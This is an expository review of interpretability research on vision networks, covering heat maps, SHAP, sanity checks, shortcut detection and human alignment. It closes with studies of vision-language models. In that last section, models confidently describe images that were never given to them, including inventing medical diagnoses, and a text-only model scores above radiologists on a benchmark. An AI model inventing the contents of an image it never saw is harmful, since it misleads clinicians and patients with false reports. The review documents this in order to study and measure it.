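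Hou tested whether two of these models had learned only general habits, such as people's tendency to confuse bears with dogs. Before training, Hou swapped people's answers between pictures of the same class and distortion. On the original collection, this made predictions worse every time, so the models had learned something about individual pictures. In the separate experiment, training on the unswapped answers gave no consistent advantage. Even a model that correctly predicts a person's answer of "dog" might use different parts of the picture than the person did.

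### Which objects belong together

The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* describes a 2025 comparison by Mahner, Hebart and colleagues that did not depend on labels. It used about five million human judgments on pictures of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and picked the odd one out. The researchers obtained comparable judgments from several image-recognition networks, then used the same algorithm on both sets to find the properties, or "dimensions", that would explain them.

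People relied mainly on what the objects were and what they knew about them, such as whether something was an animal or had to do with fire. Networks gave more weight to visual properties such as shape and colour. The two sets of dimensions looked much alike at first. One of the networks' dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but a direct comparison with the human dimension showed that it left out many animals and included many things that were not animals. It had still passed several common tests, in which the researchers checked which parts of images drove it, generated new pictures that matched it, and edited pictures to remove it.

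Someone who saw only the highest-scoring pictures would have named the dimension "animal-related" and explained the network's decisions with a concept that the dimension only approximated. The human data are limited too, because choosing the odd one out encourages people to think about meaning, and they may rely more on visual properties when they simply recognise an elephant.

### Can people predict a network's mistakes?

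Differences in the evidence people and networks use would matter less if people could predict a network's mistakes, because a supervisor could then watch for the risky cases. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly with "fooling" images, which look like meaningless patterns but which a network confidently labels as familiar objects. For example, AlexNet labeled a golden blob a "bagel". In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 such images and, for each, guessed whether the network had given it one label or another, which was taken from a different image. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance.

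In another experiment, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% when they said what the image looked like, without trying to think like a machine. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to networks' mistakes than researchers had assumed.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how agreement was counted. Participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images. Anyone who matched the network on at least two images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched on one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average person matched the network on only about 10% of images, though guessing would give 2%. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement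 was no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. For ten of the images, they chose alternative labels that also fit those cues. For example, the network classified an image with a bright orange curve as a volcano, so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, against the 25% expected from guessing. Another group, given randomly chosen alternatives, picked it 49.8% of the time.

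Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection. In one experiment, they had people choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and most people still favoured the first more often than not. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second may not have been a tempting alternative for people. They selected their own alternatives subjectively, to make the test hard. However, the network had all of those labels among its 1,000 options and still chose "volcano" with near certainty.

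Measured agreement between people and networks also depends on which images are tested. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement even for eight images that resemble television static. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images by a different method, and people did no better than chance on any of them. They also collected images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Any two networks gave such an image the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were competitive.

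The two teams' results are compatible. People notice some of the cues that networks respond to, which helps them choose between very different labels but isn't enough to predict which label a network will actually give. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence that people have some of this sensitivity, because slight alterations designed to mislead networks influenced people too. The effect on people seems to be small. In an earlier experiment that Dujmović and colleagues describe, people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and their accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks confidently mislabelled the same pictures.

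### Are more accurate networks less like people?

VGG, the least accurate of Zhang and colleagues' three networks, was also the least like people. The pattern becomes more complicated with many more networks. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used an online game called ClickMe, in which people marked the parts of a picture that they thought a computer should use to recognise the object. The researchers compared the resulting maps with heat maps showing how strongly each pixel would affect a network's score.

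As networks became more accurate, their maps at first grew more like people's. The best match came from a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, which accounted for about half of the variation in people's maps. This makes sense because adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns too faint for people to see. In networks more accurate than this one, the match fell sharply, and some of their maps highlighted backgrounds or watermarks. Fel and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that the match declined as accuracy rose.

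Linsley and colleagues found a similar turning point when they tested how well networks predict the recorded activity of neurons in a region of the monkey brain involved in object recognition. Predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then got worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019.

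The map results depend on the heat maps being accurate. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) compared six ways of making heat maps for the same answers from a single vision-language model, using questions about pictures for which people had also produced attention maps. Depending on the method, the correlation with people's maps ranged from −0.15 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that both ranked all regions in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. An earlier study had reported −0.20 with another method and concluded that such models attend to very different parts of an image from people, though it used a different model and perhaps different questions. So part of the decline that Linsley and colleagues found could come from heat maps that work less well on newer networks. The recordings from neurons avoid this problem, but they don't show which part of a picture decides a label.

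A network's design also affects which parts of an image it seems to use. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people as they described 200 photographs or said what a person in them was paying attention to. They trained four captioning models on the same data, combining two designs for the image-processing component with two for the caption-writing component. Each model has attention weights, which set how much it uses each patch of the image as it generates the caption. The design of the caption-writing component made the larger difference. Agreement between the weights and people's gaze was 81 to 89% of the agreement between two people when that component was an LSTM, an older design, and 47 to 74% when it was a transformer.

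These percentages sound high because people agree so little with each other. The correlation between two people's gaze maps averaged only 0.25 for one task and 0.27 for the other, so the best model's correlation with people was about 0.24. The LSTM models spread their attention widely and changed it less between the two tasks than people did, while the transformers' attention was more concentrated and changed more than people's. A model can therefore look in roughly the same places as people but adapt differently to a question. For the transformers, Christian and colleagues reported only the set of attention weights, out of 32, that matched people best, which raised the transformers' scores.

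The most accurate image classifiers have probably become less like people in which parts of an image they rely on, but estimates of how much less depend on heat maps that may be unreliable. Their errors have not clearly become less human-like. Linsley and colleagues note that networks' error patterns had grown more human-like as accuracy rose, and in Xu and colleagues' tests, vision-language models came closest to people.

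### What a match or a mismatch can mean

A map shows only which part of the picture mattered, so two maps can match even if the person and the network used different features. Zhang and colleagues' score of 0.89 has the same limit because it counts segments, not what is in them.

Two maps can also differ when both mark good evidence. In one of Shen's examples, the question was what type of court a photograph of a tennis match showed. People's attention map centred on the player. The model correctly answered clay, and its heat map marked the orange surface and the lines, which are arguably better evidence. In another picture, the question was whether people in a boat were moving forward or backward. People's map followed the boat, and the model's marked the oars and the splash. A score based on similarity to people would penalise the model in both cases.

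Shen also tested the maps by altering the picture and measuring the model's confidence in its answer. When a program blurred the picture and then restored the regions that people had marked, the model regained 50% of its original confidence, averaged over the first 30% of the picture. When the program instead restored the regions in the model's own GLIMPSE heat map, the figure was 42%. Removing people's regions also reduced the model's confidence slightly more than removing the heat map's regions. The model's answers therefore depended on the regions people had marked at least as much as on those in its heat map, although the two maps correlated at only 0.25. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the model used different evidence from people.

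Human maps don't record people's reasons either. Clicks show what people believe is important after they have been shown the label. Eye movements include glances that didn't affect the answer, and they can miss things people noticed without looking straight at them. If two people's gaze maps correlate at only about 0.25 while both describe the same scene, a low correlation between a person's map and a network's is weak evidence that their reasons differ.

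People's reasons need intervention tests just as a network's do. Linsley and colleagues describe an early experiment by Ullman and colleagues that tested both people and networks. Removing a few pixels could make an object unrecognisable to people, as if recognition depended on a single detail, but the networks of the time did not fail so suddenly. The experiment used very few pictures, so it is uncertain how general the difference is.

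## How heat maps are computed and when they misreport the network

The heat-map methods that Shen compared disagreed partly because each measures something different. All the methods below start with a trained network, one image, and the score *S* that the network gives to one class.

### The gradient

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel:

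*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

If the slope for a pixel is 2, raising its brightness by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Many maps show only the size of the slope, so the brightest spots are the pixels where a tiny change would affect the score most. Programs use the same slopes to make adversarial examples.

Tiny changes to an image don't always reveal what the network relied on. Suppose a score equals 2*r*, up to a maximum of 1, where *r* is the redness of a sign. At a redness of 0.8, the score is at its maximum, so making the sign slightly paler has no effect and the gradient is zero. The sign would be blank on the map, even though removing all the red would reduce the score to zero.

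A variant called Integrated Gradients avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline image *x̄*, often plain black, and turns it gradually into the real image. It then multiplies the average slope along the way by the total change in each pixel:

*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

In the example, the slope is 2 until the redness reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so it averages 1.25 between 0 and 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, which is the whole score. But with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit because *x* − *x̄* is zero. The black truck on a no-trucks sign would stay blank on the map even if the network relied on it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier work in which an average image gave better results than an all-zero baseline, though the right choice depended on the task.

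Two other variants matter for the tests described below. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image, which makes the map less speckled. Guided Backpropagation works back through the network and discards negative values at each layer, which produces crisp outlines.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer contains many feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For every feature map *A*ᵏ, Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all *Z* cells of the grid:

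αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

This gives each pattern one weight. The program then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Suppose two patterns have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the first has strength 4 and the second has strength 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with strengths 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so evidence against the class disappears from the map.

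For VGG and AlexNet, the heat map starts as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the program stretches over the whole image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but the finished map looks smooth, which makes it seem more precise than it is. The program also gives each pattern the same weight everywhere in the image, so if a pattern affects the score in only one corner, the map can still highlight it wherever it appears.

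Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a direct test in which they covered patches of the image and measured how the score changed. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this test was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives, but 0.254 is a weak correlation.

A Grad-CAM map also depends on which class the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the right animals, even though the network had given both a probability of almost zero. The researchers present this as a strength, but someone who saw only the map for "cat" could easily think the network had recognised the cat.

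### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measures what happens to the score when parts of the image are missing. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose that an image has two segments, A and B. The network's score is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.6 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both. How much each segment adds depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

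| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two contributions add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For *M* segments, the contribution of segment *i* is

φᵢ = Σ |*T*|! (*M* − |*T*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)]

where *v*(*T*) is the score when only the segments in the set *T* are visible, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the segments in *T* come before *i*.

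An image with 50 segments, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of segments, so programs estimate the contributions from a sample. Models that answer in words require even more computation because every word has its own score. Shen's method, GLIMPSE, avoids masking by combining the model's attention weights with their gradients for each word. It then merges the results into one map for the whole answer, giving more weight to words that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

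Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method of its type with three properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing part gets no credit, and a segment's contribution never falls when a change to the network makes that segment matter more. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the theorem takes the scores *v*(*T*) as given. Someone still has to decide what the network receives in place of a missing segment.

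### What it means to remove part of an image

A network needs a value for every pixel, so a program can't leave a segment out. Lundberg and Lee define the score with a segment missing as the average score over all the ways that segment could look, given the visible parts. For a chest X-ray with one lung hidden, that would mean generating many lungs that fit the rest of the patient's chest. In practice, programs take shortcuts, such as pasting in pieces of other images whether or not they fit, or filling the gap with an average colour. LIME, a related method, fills each hidden segment with the average of neighbouring pixels.

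The filler can change which segment seems more important. Suppose the scores above came from grey filler, and the program now blurs the hidden segments instead. Some evidence survives the blur, and the scores become 0.2 with neither segment sharp, 0.6 with only A, 0.7 with only B, and 0.9 with both. A's contribution falls to 0.3 and B's rises to 0.4. B now ranks first, although the network and the image have not changed.

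As the scores for *MorphoSHAP* showed, the filler also affects tests of heat maps. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 methods on one ResNet-50 by erasing the pixels that each map ranked highest and recording how quickly the score fell. The ranking of the methods changed with the filler. The paper proved that this happens even for a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Integrated Gradients is among the best methods when the filler is zeros, while the plain gradient is among the best when the filler is random noise.

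Picard and colleagues also gave the network images that contained only filler. With most fillers, the network confidently assigned these images to a class. Fillers that removed more information also made images more unusual for the network, so a drop in the score might reflect the unusual image rather than the missing evidence. They propose generating a filler for each network that leaves its final layer of features at zero. This improved the balance between removing information and keeping images from becoming unusual, but using a different filler for each network makes networks harder to compare.

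*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested whether heat maps for a detector of AI-generated images could locate 368 edits whose positions were known. Changing the filler from blur to an average colour changed how the methods ranked, and there was no good evidence with either filler that any method beat a random map. In one version of the analysis, the detector recognised only 20 of the edits, so there may have been little for the maps to show. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that results on medical images depended on the filler in a similar way, and it found no clear criterion for choosing one.

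When researchers replace part of an image to test whether a network relies on it, they can measure the effect of the filler and subtract it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) does this for networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. A black patch would itself affect the estimate, so the method fills the heart chamber with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. It then does the same to another region of equal size. If the first change moves the estimate by 12 points and the second by 5, the chamber itself accounts for 7 of the 12 points.

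The method also removes the region the heat map marked, except where it overlaps the chamber. This can reveal when the network really does rely on something outside the chamber and the map correctly shows it, which comparing the map with a doctor's drawing would miss.

### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

If a heat map marks the lower part of a lung, the network might have responded to a lesion there, to the texture of the tissue, or to a scanner artefact. Grad-CAM cannot separate these because it adds all the feature maps together. A feature map that responds to lesions and one that responds to scanner noise highlight the same area if the lesion and the noise are in the same place. SHAP gives each segment of the image a single number that covers everything in it. The gradient shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the network's score, but few people could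 recognise a lesion or a texture from thousands of such values.

Sometimes the image makes it fairly clear which feature a heat map reflects. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" marked the lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked the cap. In the lung, several candidate features share one location, so someone would have to edit them separately to tell which one matters, for example by removing the lesion while keeping the texture.

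### Tests with randomised networks

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a heat map that shows what a network learned should change when the network's parameters are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception-V3 and smaller networks. They randomized the parameters one block at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original.

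The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even after random values had replaced everything the network had learned. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had created by multiplying Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together to get sharper pictures. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized.

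In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer might have accepted that map as a sensible explanation.

Some heat maps misreport the network because the method mostly reproduces the image. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes by the pixel values (minus the baseline), so a bird's shape is visible even when the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and the two looked strikingly similar. A map that outlines the object can therefore look like a plausible explanation whatever the network has learned.

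Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network's parameters, but the map could still mark the wrong region.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made a harder test by planting shortcuts. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

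To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched to the tag's class, and as normal only if fewer than 10% did. They then measured how visually similar each heat map was to an ideal map that marked only the tag. On this measure, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity, and two random images score close to zero. The figures below are for hand X-rays with the tag.

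| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable degree when the network ignored it. For dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). The sharp edges of the printed letters may explain this, since some of these methods closely resemble edge detectors. Both maps are also blank over most of the image, which may raise all the scores. Even so, a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network used it.

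None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to mark. A developer who doesn't know about the tag and examines only images without it has another problem, because a map of an untagged image can't mark a tag. The two networks' maps of such images did differ quite a lot, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, but a developer normally has no clean network for comparison.

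The study did not include Grad-CAM or SHAP, and its similarity measure may have affected its results. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all.

### Concepts instead of regions

Concept-based explanations try to show which visual properties affect a network's output, information that a heat map leaves out. The best-known method, TCAV, starts with one set of example images that share a property people can name, such as stripes, and another set without it. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". Because it tests a named property across many images, it can distinguish stripes from shape even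 when both occupy the same place.

In the 2022 tests, TCAV detected the hospital tag and the planted stripes and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps did, but it missed the background blur even when the researchers tested for it by name. It also gave no warning when the tag was missing from the list of concepts, because the scores for the medical concepts were similar for both networks. A concept's name can also mislead, as with the network property that looked "animal-related" but left out many animals.

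### What SHAP values cannot guarantee

The failures so far might only mean that researchers need better formulas. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods has a limit that no refinement within the family can remove. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both belong to it because they have two properties:

- Completeness: the contributions of all features add up to the score for the image minus the average score for the baseline.
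- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

People often use these methods to find out how the score would change if a feature of this particular image changed somewhat, but the feature's contribution may not tell them. In a case with one feature, if a network scores an X-ray 0.2 without a watermark and 0.7 with the watermark at its actual brightness, then by completeness the watermark's contribution is 0.5. Other networks could give the same two scores, and therefore the same contribution, but differ in whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same if the watermark became slightly brighter.

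The theorem holds under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, as a black image or a typical training set does. The set of possible networks must also be varied enough that the score inside this range does not determine the score outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere.

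Under these assumptions, suppose that a user applies some rule to the contribution to decide whether the network responds to the watermark. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it finds none when there is none. Both refer to the least favourable network. For every possible rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the contribution can guarantee anything better.

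Because real training may never produce the least favourable networks, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the contribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections and tested whether heat maps could predict the effect of changing single pixels. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and the plain gradient all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, SmoothGrad, LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better. A single pixel barely affects most scores, so the image experiment is weak evidence about the larger regions that people look at in a heat map.

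The theorem does not make SHAP values wrong. They correctly divide the difference between the image and the baseline, but this often isn't what the user wants to know. For small enough changes, the gradient gives a reliable answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and running the network each time. If the score can never change more than *L* times as fast as the feature, then *n* random changes of up to δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

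1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five changes give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary together, detecting it more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs of the network.

### Similar predictions, different maps

Some researchers study people by training a network to predict human judgments and then treating its heat map as a guide to what people looked for. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether this works for judgments of how authentic an AI-generated image looks. They used 1,367 images that 25 people had rated. They kept six existing image networks fixed and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average rating. They trained each add-on ten times, with different random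 seeds and divisions of the images.

People somewhat disagreed in their ratings, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with them. The best networks reached about 0.63, or nearly 80% of that limit. Images rated as more authentic also tended to be rated higher in technical quality (a correlation of 0.84), so the researchers calculated how well each network predicted authenticity after removing the part that quality could explain.

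| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | After removing quality | Similarity of Grad-CAM maps across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through quality, but their heat maps were as stable as any other network's. A heat map that stays the same after retraining therefore does not necessarily show the evidence that people used.

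Maps from different networks agreed much less. Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate correlations on average. The researchers also made maps by covering small squares of each image and recording how the prediction changed. The correlations between networks for these maps were near zero, except between the two VGGs, at 0.35. Agreement was also low with LIME. For some images, all the networks' maps were fairly similar, but these images could not be identified from the networks' predictions alone.

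Suppose two networks predict people's ratings of portraits equally well, but one's heat map marks the hands and the other's marks the background. Malformed hands and odd backgrounds often occur together, as the letters and octagon on a stop sign do, so a network could predict the ratings from either. The ratings are no reason to prefer one map over the other, and people might have used neither cue.

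The study's stability figures are high partly because the main part of each network never changed. Covering tiny squares produces noisy maps, which lowers the correlations between networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not test whether the maps were faithful to these particular networks. The disagreement could mean that the networks used different evidence or that the maps misreported similar evidence, and in either case a single network's map is weak evidence about people.

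### Finding faults with heat maps

Defenders of heat maps can point to faults in networks that developers found by using the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on similar pictures but got only 82% right on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

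The map could be somewhat inaccurate and still help, because the researchers used it only to form a suspicion, which they confirmed by counting the pictures and retraining the network. A false lead would have wasted some of their time, but a doctor who accepts a wrong map may harm a patient.

It also helped that the researchers could recognise the suspicious cue. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that heat maps helped people understand a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, but did not help them understand one that made more varied mistakes on ImageNet. Heat-map methods that scored higher on tests of faithfulness were not reliably more helpful.

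Adebayo and colleagues (2022) recommend that developers who already suspect a visible shortcut, such as a tag, make the heat map from an image that contains it and for the class that the shortcut predicts. Their maps also marked tags that the network ignored, so the developer should then remove the tag and check whether the network's label changes.

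## Models that explain what they see in words

A vision-language model can name evidence that a heat map can only locate. When asked why a sign is a stop sign, it can answer that the sign is an octagon or has the word STOP on it. This explanation shows which feature mattered only if it reports what the model's answer depended on. The model generates the explanation just as it generates the answer, and much of the explanation can come from the question alone.

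### How an image becomes part of a sentence

A vision-language model turns the image into tokens, the units that it also uses for words and pieces of words. In the models that Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied, the image tokens come first and the question follows. The model predicts each token of the answer from everything before it. For an image *v*, a question *q* and an answer with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on,

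*p*(answer | *v*, *q*) = *p*(*a*₁ | *v*, *q*) × *p*(*a*₂ | *v*, *q*, *a*₁) × …

If the image is missing, the sequence starts with the question, and the calculation works the same way. A model that has just written "The lungs are clear without focal" can continue with "consolidation" because radiology reports often do.

Training does little to make a model use the image when the question already suggests the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average losses equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the right answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 95% of the training images. A model that ignores the images and gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average loss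 of 0.20, while one that reads every image perfectly has a loss of zero. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the best model that ignores the images would have an average loss of 0.69.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so the model isn't trained to report a missing image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it instead answers as if it had been given the most likely image for that question. Images in training data tend to show something noteworthy, so that likely image would too.

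### Questions without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put together 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and gave them to models without any images. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the nonexistent image without expressing doubt, and they used GPT-5 to judge the answers. The models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged across categories, the models produced mirages over 60% of the time.

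The answers were specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, and told it that an image was attached. Diseases outnumbered "normal" results and refusals combined, and the common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

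Questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" encourage this mistake by implying that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. Mirages became more common when a prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, with most models producing them 90 to 100% of the time. The models noticed missing images more often in public chat products than through developer interfaces, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that difference. A hospital program that adds such a line automatically could therefore get a confident report even when the image failed to upload.

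### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy.

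This measure includes lucky guesses, since random guessing among five options would get 20% of questions right. With that 20% subtracted from both figures, GPT-5.1 kept about 57%. The share also varies between models. Other counts in the same paper imply that Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47% on MicroVQA.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, the model beat every image-reading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

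The comparison shows that a model can score above radiologists on this benchmark, with plausible explanations, without seeing an X-ray. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style, and the radiologists presumably had not. Weak wrong options, the frequency of each condition, and patterns in how the questions were written can all give answers away. The small model is not better at diagnosis, since it would be useless for a patient whose scan was the only source of information.

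### Why guessing made the score worse

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when tested this way than when they left out the image without comment. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored higher without being told in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

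The researchers think a model works differently when told to guess than when it behaves as though an image were there. In their view, a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question's text, while one that behaves as though it has an image can also use patterns that it learned from similar questions but does not state. This is plausible but unproven, and they did not examine the model's internal workings. The guessing instruction also changed the prompt in other ways, such as by asking for a written reason. Wording matters, because Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark. Whatever the explanation, developers who rely on the guessing test will miss some questions that a model can answer from text.

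Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right and test all the models on the rest, this time with images. The table gives accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
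| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

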